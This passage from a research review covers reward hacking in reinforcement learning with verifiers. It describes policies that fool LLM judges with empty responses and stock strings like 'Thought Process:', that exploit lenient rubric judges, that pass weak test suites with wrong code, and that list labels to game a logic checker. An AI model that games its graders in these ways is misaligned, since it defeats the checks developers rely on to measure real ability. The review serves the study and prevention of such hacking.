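Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, provide the missing kind of evidence, though for a different judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general-purpose model from April 2025. They used GRPO to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on 500 MATH problems. They did ten runs with different random seeds, each with 500 steps and 8,000 responses, and counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses.

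Five of the ten runs on one dataset collapsed, as did three of the ten on GSM8K. Across both datasets, 88% of the false positives were empty responses. A few hundred others imitated the text that surrounds a chatbot conversation, such as "You are a helpful assistant", although nobody had shown the policy any of these strings.

The GRPO formula suggests why a policy that has begun to write empty responses tends to keep writing them. Each group in these runs had four rollouts. Suppose three are empty and the judge accepts them, while the fourth is a real attempt at the problem. If the attempt is wrong and the judge rejects it, it gets an advantage of −1.73 and each empty response gets +0.58. If the attempt is correct, the judge accepts all four and every advantage is zero, so the correct solution is not reinforced over the empty ones. When all four rollouts are empty and accepted, the advantages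 are again zero, and the rewards do not push the policy away from empty responses. Gupta and Joshi report that the collapsed runs on MATH had mostly settled on empty responses within about 170 steps.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge on 10,000 examples to make it harder to fool. Half were correct answers, and the other half mixed realistic wrong answers with strings that had fooled the judge or related models. They repeated the training with the same ten seeds per dataset.

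| Ten runs on MATH | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong responses accepted per run, on average | 655 | 42 |
| Share of accepted responses that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| True accuracy of the policy | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| Average response length in the last 30 steps | 34 words | 85 words |

No run on GSM8K collapsed with the hardened judge either. The difference between three collapses and none could be chance, but the counts of accepted wrong responses leave little doubt that hardening helped. When each of the ten original runs is paired with each of the ten hardened runs, the original judge accepted more wrong responses in about 97 of the 100 pairs on MATH and 94 on GSM8K. The total number of accepted empty responses fell from 11,594 to 74. The accuracy figures are less certain, because Li and colleagues measured accuracy with a rough program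 that looks for the reference answer in the response. In two of the ten hardened runs on MATH, the responses still shrank to fewer than 30 words, although the judge accepted few wrong ones.

Results from the small policy probably overstate the danger for stronger ones. A model with half a billion parameters solves few MATH problems, so it earns little reward from correct answers compared with what an exploit can earn. When Li and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter policy with the original judge, three runs had 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold they set for a collapse. They take this as evidence that reward hacking persists at that size, but some of the false positives may have been ordinary misjudgements. Zhao and colleagues' failed run is better evidence that a policy of that size can collapse completely.

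### Newer judges and newly found strings

Li and colleagues also tried Zhao and colleagues' ten keys on judges that the original test had not covered. They report the share of questions on which at least one of the ten keys worked:

| Judge | Released | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Multi-subject RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | April 2025 | 87% | 89% | 98% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | April 2025 | 82% | 83% | 98% | 79% |
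| Gemma-3-4B | March 2025 | 42% | 61% | 92% | 77% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2024 | 33% | 68% | 99% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | September 2024 | 86% | 75% | 99% | 28% |

These percentages look worse than the averages in the earlier table partly because Li and colleagues count a question if at least one key works on it. If each of ten keys worked on 15% of questions, independently of the others, at least one would work on 80%. Still, the table shows that general-purpose models had this weakness as late as the spring of 2025.

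No one appears to have published a test of these keys on judges released in 2026. The master-key rates in Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey are Zhao and colleagues' figures for older models. Current judges may do much better, since o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 already resisted most of the keys on several benchmarks.

Hardened judges can still accept empty answers. The judge that Li and colleagues hardened most thoroughly was Omni-Judge, a specialised model from October 2024 that they did not use in the runs described above. Its false positive rate was still 12.3% when they tested it on 3,954 strings found after the hardening. A simpler version of the same fine-tuning, which drew on the same pool of strings but did not balance the different types, left the rate at 31%, so variety among the fake answers mattered more than their number. Master-RM-7B resisted strings that its developers had never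 seen fairly well. It accepted at least one string from Li and colleagues' pool on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

Static rates again predicted training results poorly. Without hardening, Omni-Judge accepted at least one of Li and colleagues' strings on more than 96% of the questions in each mathematics benchmark. Yet a small policy model trained against it did not collapse, because it never produced the strings that worked. In the same static test, General-verifier accepted strings on less than 4% of the questions in every benchmark, but all five training runs that used it as the reward collapsed. The policy wrote solutions that broke off before the answer, and the judge made up an answer and approved it.

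Even the static rates for the same judge differ between the two papers. Li and colleagues found that the ten master keys almost never worked on general-verifier or Omni-Judge, while Zhao and colleagues reported average false positive rates of 9.7% and 14.3%, respectively. Li and colleagues read the verdict from the first word of the judge's output, but these two judges normally write a longer assessment, which may explain the gap. If so, a judge's false positive rate depends on its prompt and output format, and a developer who changes either one needs to measure the rate again.

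A simple check would have caught most of the responses behind these collapses. "Thought Process:", an empty response and a solution that breaks off early all lack a final answer, so a program that looks for a filled answer box could reject them before the judge sees them. Li and colleagues say they did not evaluate such a check. It would not have stopped Huang and colleagues' policy, which submitted its bracket as a final answer, and it is harder to apply when the answer is a paragraph of free text.

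## LLM judges on plausible wrong answers and on rubrics

A wrong final answer that looks plausible is harder to filter out than a missing one. In an example from *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the question is how many positive and negative integers 12 is a multiple of. The response finds six positive integers and six negative ones, but gives 6 as its final answer instead of 12.

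Policies write plausible wrong answers throughout training, without having to discover any trick. Researchers have tested judges on such answers with two separate benchmarks, both named VerifyBench. The results are less one-sided than those for empty answers, and some judges trained for the task mostly err by rejecting correct answers.

### Balanced and disputed answers

Yan and colleagues collected questions on mathematics, logic and general reasoning from 41 sources and had 22 models answer 8,000 of them. For each question, Llama-3.3-70B picked two apparently correct and two apparently wrong responses. At least two people labelled each response, and a more senior annotator settled disagreements. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response. The reference answers are split equally among numbers, expressions, multiple-choice options and text.

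Because half of the responses are correct, accuracy on this set converts directly into Youden's index:

$$J = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

Yan and colleagues don't report the two error rates separately.

They tested Math-Verify, general-purpose models and models trained as judges. The trained judges include the family from *xVerify* (2025), which was developed using long responses labelled by GPT-4o and human annotators, and the family from *CompassVerifier* (2025), which is intended for both grading benchmarks and rewarding policies.

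| Verifier | Kind | Accuracy, balanced set | J | Accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | rules | 67.0% | 0.34 | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | general model | 95.9% | 0.92 | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | general model | 95.8% | 0.92 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | general model | 93.2% | 0.86 | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | general model | 83.3% | 0.67 | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | general model | 61.0% | 0.22 | 33.9% |
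| CompassVerifier-32B | trained judge | 92.6% | 0.85 | 87.9% |
| xVerify-8B | trained judge | 92.0% | 0.84 | 83.1% |
| xVerify-0.5B | trained judge | 82.5% | 0.65 | 78.1% |
| Rejecting everything | – | 50.0% | 0 | 70.9% |

On the balanced set, the best general models are wrong about 4% of the time. The xVerify paper reported that even its smallest judge beat every other method except GPT-4o, but in this independent test that judge scored ten points below GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-4B.

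Math-Verify does poorly because half of the set consists of multiple-choice and text answers, which it was not built to check. Its accuracy is 85.6% on numeric answers but only 51.6% on text answers. If it accepts almost no wrong answers, as in earlier tests, it rejects about 29% of correct numeric answers and 97% of correct text answers. Even 29% is several times the rate Huang and colleagues measured, perhaps partly because some reference answers here are worked solutions. For the question about 12, the reference is a sentence listing all twelve integers.

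The LLM judges also sometimes misjudged answers because of their form. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 87% on answers with several values and to 78% on equations. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected correct answers that gave a list in a different order or left an expression unsimplified.

To build the hard set, Yan and colleagues had five strong judges grade 1.45 million responses from 18 open models, then sampled responses on which the judges split three to two. After human labelling, 1,000 remained, 291 correct and 709 wrong. A judge that rejected everything would therefore score 70.9%, and GPT-4o scored only slightly more. Math-Verify overtakes GPT-4o on this set mainly because it rejects so many responses.

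The selection also lowers the scores of the five judges used for it, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. If two or three of the five are wrong about each response, their average accuracy must lie between 40% and 60%. They averaged 60.6% in the test, presumably because they changed some verdicts when they graded the responses again. GPT-OSS-120B was not one of the five, so its lead over Qwen3-32B on this set is partly an artefact of the selection.

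Yan and colleagues attribute the surplus of wrong responses, 709 against 291 correct ones, to a tendency of larger models to accept wrong answers. The five judges did make more false positives than false negatives on these responses. At least two judges accepted each wrong response, for a total of at least 1,418 false positives, and at most three rejected each correct one, for a total of at most 873 false negatives. But the same surplus would appear with equal false positive and false negative rates if most of the 1.45 million responses were wrong, which is plausible because several of the models that wrote them were small.

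### False positives and false negatives in expert-level mathematics

The other benchmark, *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), contains 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, at the level of university courses or academic competitions. A single reasoning model, QwQ-32B, answered them all, in responses averaging more than 4,500 tokens. Two annotators labelled each response, and an independent reviewer checked their work. The annotators marked a response wrong if it derived the correct result but stated a different final answer.

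The published results give accuracy and recall but no false positive rates. The mathematics results are enough to calculate them, because all the recall figures fit a total of 362 correct responses and the accuracy figures below fit 999 responses overall, which leaves 637 wrong ones. For example, xVerify-8B's accuracy of 81.58% means it gave 815 right verdicts. Its recall of 55.80% means it accepted 202 correct responses, so it must have rejected 613 wrong ones to reach 815. It therefore accepted 24 of the 637 wrong responses, or 3.8%. The table applies this calculation to judges that read the whole response and could write up to 4,000 tokens before their verdict.

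| Judge | Accuracy | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-3B | 81.2% | 43.1% | 5.0% |
| xVerify-8B | 81.6% | 44.2% | 3.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fine-tuned by Huang and colleagues | 76.2% | 18.8% | 26.7% |
| General-verifier | 68.8% | 11.9% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.4% | 19.9% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.8% | 25.7% | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.4% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

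The xVerify judges behave like rule-based checkers on these questions, accepting few wrong responses but rejecting more than two in five correct ones. In the other three subjects, xVerify-8B rejected between 3.5% and 9% of correct responses, so the problem is specific to difficult mathematics. General-verifier instead accepted 42% of the wrong responses here, where responses were very long, although it was the best judge on the rejected answers in Huang and colleagues' static test.

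Accuracy hides these differences. xVerify-8B is five points more accurate than Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, the one whose trained policy learned to submit brackets, but scores slightly lower on Youden's index (0.52 against 0.55). The rankings differ because almost two thirds of the mathematics responses were wrong, which makes accuracy favour a strict judge.

Some judges also rank differently on the two benchmarks. Qwen3-8B was more accurate than xVerify-8B in Yan and colleagues' balanced test (94.0% against 92.0%) but less accurate over the four sciences in Li, Li and colleagues' test (84.4% against 90.1%). This may be partly because Yan and colleagues gave each trained judge its own prompt and the general models a different one, while Li, Li and colleagues gave every model the prompt written for xVerify.

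Li, Li and colleagues recommend using a general model as a first filter and a trained judge as a second. A response would have to pass both, unlike with a hybrid verifier. With xVerify-8B as the second judge, the pair would accept at most 3.8% of the wrong mathematics responses but reject at least 44% of the correct ones. That might suit a developer who worries more about reward hacking than about losing data, but the benchmark includes no training runs to test this.

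### What a more accurate judge adds in training

Yan and colleagues tested four of their LLM judges in training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on DeepMath-103K, a large set of difficult mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per question. On the balanced set, the judges had scored 61.0% (Llama-3.2-3B), 81.1% (Qwen3-1.7B), 92.0% (Qwen3-4B) and 94.8% (GPT-OSS-20B). According to Gupta and Joshi, training with either of the two lowest-scoring judges made the policy worse than it was at the start, while training with either of the other two improved it.

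This is good evidence that judge accuracy matters, but four judges are too few to show where the turning point lies between 81% and 92%, or whether there is only one. Math-Verify scores 67%, below Qwen3-1.7B, yet rule-based rewards have trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Math-Verify's score is low mostly because of kinds of answers that DeepSeek left out, and most of its errors are rejections. A threshold for LLM judges on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about a verifier with a different mix of errors.

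It is also unclear why Qwen3-1.7B did harm. Its Youden's index on the stored responses was 0.62, so it distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well and might have been expected to slow learning rather than cause a decline. The policy may have found wrong answers that this judge is unusually likely to accept. Yan and colleagues list reward hacking as a problem their work leaves open and don't report an independent reward that would reveal it.

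In a second experiment, they used judges to filter a fixed set of solutions, then fine-tuned another model on the solutions that passed. GPT-OSS-20B was a better filter than Llama-3.1-8B on all three benchmarks they tried. Judge accuracy helped even though the model that wrote the solutions never learned from the verdicts and so could not adapt to a judge's weaknesses.

Above a certain level, though, a more accurate verifier may improve training only a little. Yan and colleagues found the xVerify judges 15 to 25 points more accurate than Math-Verify on stored responses, but in the xVerify developers' own comparison, training with xVerify instead of Math-Verify gained only 0.8 points. One likely reason, which Gupta and Joshi mention, is that the policy trained with Math-Verify learned to put its answers in the box the checker looks for. This removes errors that still count in a test on stored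 responses.

### Judges without a reference answer

All the judges so far could compare the response with a reference answer. Yan and colleagues also tested twelve models without the reference answer. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and that of Qwen3-8B from 94.0% to 75.8%. Eleven of the twelve models lost between 5 and 19 percentage points. The other, a one-billion-parameter model, did worse than chance with or without the reference answer.

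Without a reference, the judge has to work out whether the answer is right, and this seems to get harder as the model that wrote the answer improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) examines this on mathematics, knowledge and language problems with objective answers. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge in the study accepted 32% of the wrong responses from a weak model but 83% of those from a strong one. A likely explanation is that a strong model's remaining mistakes are on questions the judge would also get wrong, and that its wrong solutions contain fewer visible slips.

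A judge can accept fewer wrong answers even when its false positive rate is higher. If the weak model gets 300 of 1,000 questions right, the judge accepts 224 of its 700 wrong answers. If the strong model gets 900 right, the judge accepts 83 of its 100 wrong answers. Most of the accepted answers are correct in the second case, but the judge contributes little to that. It rejects only 17% of the wrong answers, so its Youden's index can't be higher than 0.17.

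The same judge's false negatives were concentrated on hard problems. It rejected 49.0% of the correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. This is a problem for GRPO because, on a hard question with one correct rollout in a group of eight, the judge would reject that rollout about half the time and might accept one of the other seven.

These figures compare different answering models outside training. A policy also gets stronger as it trains, so its judge may well become less reliable in the same way. But Gupta and Joshi treat this as a hypothesis for judges that have a reference answer.

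### Rubrics in medicine and science

Many questions have no single reference answer. For a medical question, a developer can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "advises the patient to see a doctor if the fever lasts". A judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and g is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. The formula assumes positive weights. A response can get partial credit, so each wrong verdict on a criterion shifts the reward slightly.

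Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a policy exploits such errors. Their reference was a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). They first compared candidate judges' verdicts with the panel's majority vote on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions.

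| Judge | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly refused, medicine | Wrongly credited, science | Wrongly refused, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Mahmoud and colleagues call these false positive and false negative rates, but they are shares of all criteria, since together with the share of agreement they add up to 100%. Measuring wrong acceptances against the unmet criteria, and wrong rejections against the met ones, can change which error looks larger. Suppose 30% of the medical criteria were met, which is plausible because the untrained policy met 28% of the criteria that ask for particular content. GPT-4o-mini would then have wrongly credited 14.7% of the unmet criteria and wrongly rejected 22.7% of the met ones. In science, under the same assumption,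 it would have wrongly credited 28.3% of the unmet criteria and wrongly rejected 14.7% of the met ones. Its errors lean clearly towards acceptance only in science.

A judge's score on one task is a poor guide to its score on another. Qwen3-30B-A3B correctly judged 94.0% of the responses in Yan and colleagues' balanced set, where it had a reference answer. On the medical rubrics, it agreed with the panel on only 61.9% of criteria and wrongly credited more than a third of all criteria.

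### Wrongly credited criteria during training

Mahmoud and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO in each subject, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge credited now but not at the previous checkpoint. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, the share of newly credited answers that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When GPT-4o-mini judged larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share in medicine also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

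Part of the rise could come from the policy making fewer real improvements as it runs out of things to learn, so the rise alone does not show that the policy became better at fooling the judge. If an early interval brings 61 real improvements and 39 wrong credits, the wrong share is 39%. If a later interval brings 21 real improvements and again 39 wrong credits, the share is 65%, although the judge makes no more mistakes than before.

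The reward curves give stronger evidence of hacking. The reward from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's reward rose much less and levelled off. The medical policy's score on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving and ended at 31.6%. The decline is much milder than the collapses caused by brackets and empty answers, probably because a response still has to address the question to earn credit.

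Most of the wrong credits are near misses. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each of 53,447 wrong credits, and they grouped the descriptions into three kinds:

- In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion. If a criterion asks for a drug's dose and its main side effect, for instance, a response might give only the dose.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the response implied but never stated, or a claim without the explanation that the criterion required.
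- In 29.4%, the response covered the right topic or a related idea but did not make the specific point.

The judge's prompt already said to credit a criterion only if the response met every part, so a clearer prompt might not remove the largest group of mistakes. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes overall as GPT-OSS-120B, but with nearly the same proportion in each group.

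Since the training reward from the weak judge kept rising, a developer could not have used it to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, sample responses, and compare how probable the policy finds those responses without the rubric and with it:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

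where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The measure is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write unprompted what it would write with the rubric in view. In all four runs it closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it.

The study's main weakness is that it counts a credit as wrong when the three language models on a panel rejected it. Measured against labels from medical and science experts, the panel members scored about 80 on macro-F1, where 100 is perfect agreement. GPT-OSS-120B scored about the same, and GPT-4o-mini scored four to six points lower. Experts would therefore probably also prefer the strong judge, but the exact percentages depend on the panel. The study also trained each configuration only once.

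### Wrong verdicts and bad rubrics

Even a judge that applied every criterion correctly could reward bad responses if the rubric were badly written. For example, if all the criteria reward useful facts and none penalises false ones, a policy can earn a high reward by writing long answers that contain both.

Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's responses to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the responses without it. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91 on the same scale.

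Much of this comes from how the rubrics were written. Language models generated them, and about 90% of the total weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a format. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly. Responses also became 2.8 times as long.

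But the comparison without a rubric is also biased, because its prompt instructed the models to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. A policy trained to list things was bound to do badly under those instructions. No physicians compared the responses, so it is uncertain how many patients or doctors would prefer the original model's responses. The loss of factual correctness is harder to dismiss, because few readers would accept less accurate medical answers in exchange for completeness.

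Judge errors and rubric flaws can occur together. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Better verdicts removed more than half of the loss in both fields, and most of the remainder presumably comes from the rubrics. Gupta and Joshi cite another experiment in which policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written with reference answers, and 32.0 when trained on rubrics written without them.

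*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random subset of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so that a fixed template earns reward less reliably and the rubric is harder to exploit. This may help against policies that memorise what the criteria usually reward. It should help less when a rubric lacks penalties, because if most of the criteria reward added content, a random subset usually will too.

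Judges can also prefer a style that no criterion mentions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and length among the things that sway them, and introduces a testbed that plants such biases in a judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with eight planted biases, in which policies began to exploit six after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

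### Several judges instead of one

A majority vote among several judges could remove many of these errors if the judges make their mistakes independently. With nine such judges, each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem rests on the same reasoning. Using models from different companies seems a good way to get independent mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent such judges are. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is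 the number of judges and φ the average correlation:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\varphi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Adding judges barely helps, because with errors correlated at 0.391, a panel can never be equivalent to more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. Judges with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes would have reached about 94% as a panel. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

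Some of the correlation may come from the choice of items. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which human annotators disagreed most. When judges all miss the majority label on such an item, they may share a defensible reading rather than a mistake. But the panel also amounted to only about two independent votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, and item difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

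Kohli tested neither answer checking nor rubrics, but Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that the problem extends to rubrics. Measured against the experts' labels, the unanimous verdicts of their three-model panel scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, while Claude Opus 4.6 alone scored 80.9 and 81.3.

For training, the errors that all the judges share matter most, because a majority vote can't correct them. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. A policy that learns to write such responses is rewarded by the whole panel. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write responses that also fooled a separate, stronger judge meant to reveal the hacking.

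## Test suites and logic checkers that accept wrong work

A program that runs tests or applies rules of logic can accept wrong work if it checks less than the task requires, even though the stock phrases that sway a panel of LLM judges have no effect on it. Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and all three tests use lists of positive numbers. A function that starts with zero as the largest number so far passes all three, although it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. It will pass every time the policy submits it, just as the tolerance that Xin found always lets 10,001 pass for 10,000.

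In one training experiment, wrong programs of this kind raised a policy's reward without making it noticeably worse at programming. In another, a gap in a logic checker led a policy to stop looking for the rules it was supposed to find.

### Training on weak and strengthened tests

MBPP is a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. MBPP+, a later project, added about 105 tests per task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained the same model on the same 250 tasks, once with the original tests as the reward and once with the additional tests. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the design and the main analyses before collecting the data.

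Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 400 steps, using groups of eight and no KL penalty, and ran five random seeds for each reward. The trained models then attempted 292 held-out tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from a similar set, HumanEval+. Zhang graded all the attempts with the additional tests, regardless of which tests had provided the reward.

Before training, Zhang also sampled 16 programs per task from the model. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the additional ones. Zhang defines this figure as a share of the programs that the original tests accept, which makes it one minus precision. Gupta and Joshi describe it as a share of the programs that the additional tests reject, which would be a false positive rate.

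During training, the original tests accepted 58.8% of rollouts and the additional tests 50.4%, a difference of 8.37 points in average reward. False positives account for all of it. About 8.8% of the rollouts graded by the original tests passed those tests but failed the additional ones, and without them the acceptance rate would have been 50.0%. (Zhang calls the 8.8% a share of rewarded rollouts in one place, but the counts fit only if it is a share of all rollouts.)

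On the held-out tasks, the models trained on the additional tests were only 0.20 points ahead. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points, and the upper 95% confidence bound was 0.75. The small gap is more convincing because the grader should favour the models trained on the same kind of test.

The bound is less reassuring, however, because training improved the models' scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+. The experiment can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of the average gain.

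### Wrong programs among the false positives

A program that fails an additional test isn't necessarily wrong, because some of the additional tests are faulty. They reject correct code, use inputs that the task rules out, enforce a convention that the task never states, or time out. Zhang classified all 2,821 false positives from the main experiment and found that 1,342 (47.6%) were truly wrong.

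That share had been 68.8% under the first version of the classification rules and fell as Zhang identified more faulty tests. The revised share has a wide confidence interval, from 36% to 60%, because the false positives for a task often share one cause. Language models wrote much of the analysis code, but Zhang alone made the final ruling on each task, so agreement between annotators could not be measured.

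About 7% of the programs that the original tests accepted were truly wrong, and the tests accepted roughly 9% of all truly wrong programs. By comparison, on average less than 1% of the answers accepted by the rule-based mathematics checkers in Huang and colleagues' study were wrong.

The errors were concentrated on a few tasks. The 16 samples per task had flagged 77 of the 250 training tasks as having weak tests. On those tasks, 45.9% of the accepted rollouts failed the additional tests, against 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the tests of the worst 18 tasks would remove about half of the false positives. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models and found a similar pattern:

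| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of false positives that were truly wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Correlation between false positives before and during training, by task | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Excess of false positives on flagged tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |

The share for Llama-3.2-1B is the least certain, since Zhang audited that model's programs less thoroughly and 9.3% of its failures contained invalid Python.

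### Why the wrong programs did not spread

The share of accepted programs that were false positives stayed almost level, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. It should have grown if the policy had learned to exploit the weak tests. Zhang then ran the two other models for 800 steps, with three seeds each, and again found no growth, although the Llama runs could easily have missed a small increase.

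GRPO explains part of this. Suppose a group contains two correct programs, two wrong ones that pass the tests, and four that fail. The four accepted programs each get an advantage of +1, and the four rejected ones get −1. The update makes the accepted wrong programs more likely, but it does the same for the correct ones, so it doesn't favor the wrong programs over the correct ones.

The reward favours wrong programs when they are the only ones accepted. This happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, mostly on tasks where the policy rarely wrote a correct one. But the untrained models already made the same mistakes on those tasks. Of the 11 recurring wrong outputs Zhang examined, nine made up at least as large a share of false positives before training as after. Zhang concludes that the tests selected errors the model was already making and did not introduce new ones.

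A wrong program that passes one task's tests is also of little use on other tasks. Zhao and colleagues' policy could write "Thought Process:" in reply to any question, but a function that mishandles negative numbers helps only on tasks whose tests omit them. Zhang found no general trick for passing tests in any model's false positives. All 55 truly wrong programs from the task that most persistently produced false positives were different.

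The policy also had few chances to learn a separate trick for every task. Zhang's counts imply about 6,400 rollouts per run, or 800 groups for 250 tasks, so each task came up only about three times, or about six times in the longer runs. In Xu and colleagues' training, each question came up 12 times. The experiment is therefore good evidence that weak tests do little harm in a short run with a small model, but weak evidence about training that repeats the same tasks many times.

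The one sign of local harm was on the 47 held-out MBPP tasks with weak tests, where the Qwen models trained on the original tests ended 1.6 points behind. But five tasks accounted for most of that difference, and the DeepSeek models showed a difference of similar size in the opposite direction.

### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a checker that has the same gap on every task. Each task gives descriptions of several trains and the direction each one goes, east or west. The goal is to find a rule that explains the difference. In a simple case, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A correct rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

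The same rule can be written in many forms, so the checker has to apply the submitted rule to the trains in the task and compare the resulting labels with the correct ones. But a response that only lists each train's label, such as "train0 goes east", also produces the correct labels, and the checker accepts it. The policy can copy this list from the question without finding any pattern.

Some lists were less obvious. GPT-5 once submitted a formally valid rule under which a train goes east if it has any car on a list that starts with car0_1 and continues through the eastbound trains.

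Helff and colleagues detect both kinds of list by checking each response again on a renamed copy of the task. If train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1 while the colours stay the same, the rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but a list of the old names gives none of them. A response that passes on the original task and fails on the renamed one is therefore a shortcut. The check needs only the model's final answer.

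The test covered 1,000 tasks at four levels of difficulty, and the table shows results on the 250 hardest. The last column is the sum of true solutions and shortcuts, which is the score the original checker would give.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Score under the original checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
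| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 2% | 0 | 2% |

The original checker would score GPT-5 Nano 26 points higher than GPT-5 on these tasks, although GPT-5 Nano found a real rule for only 3% of them.

The comparison by Helff and colleagues only partly supports their conclusion that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. None of the models they classify as trained without it produced any shortcuts. But GPT-5 Nano alone produced about three quarters of all the shortcuts, two of the three Olmo models trained with RLVR produced none, and the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models.

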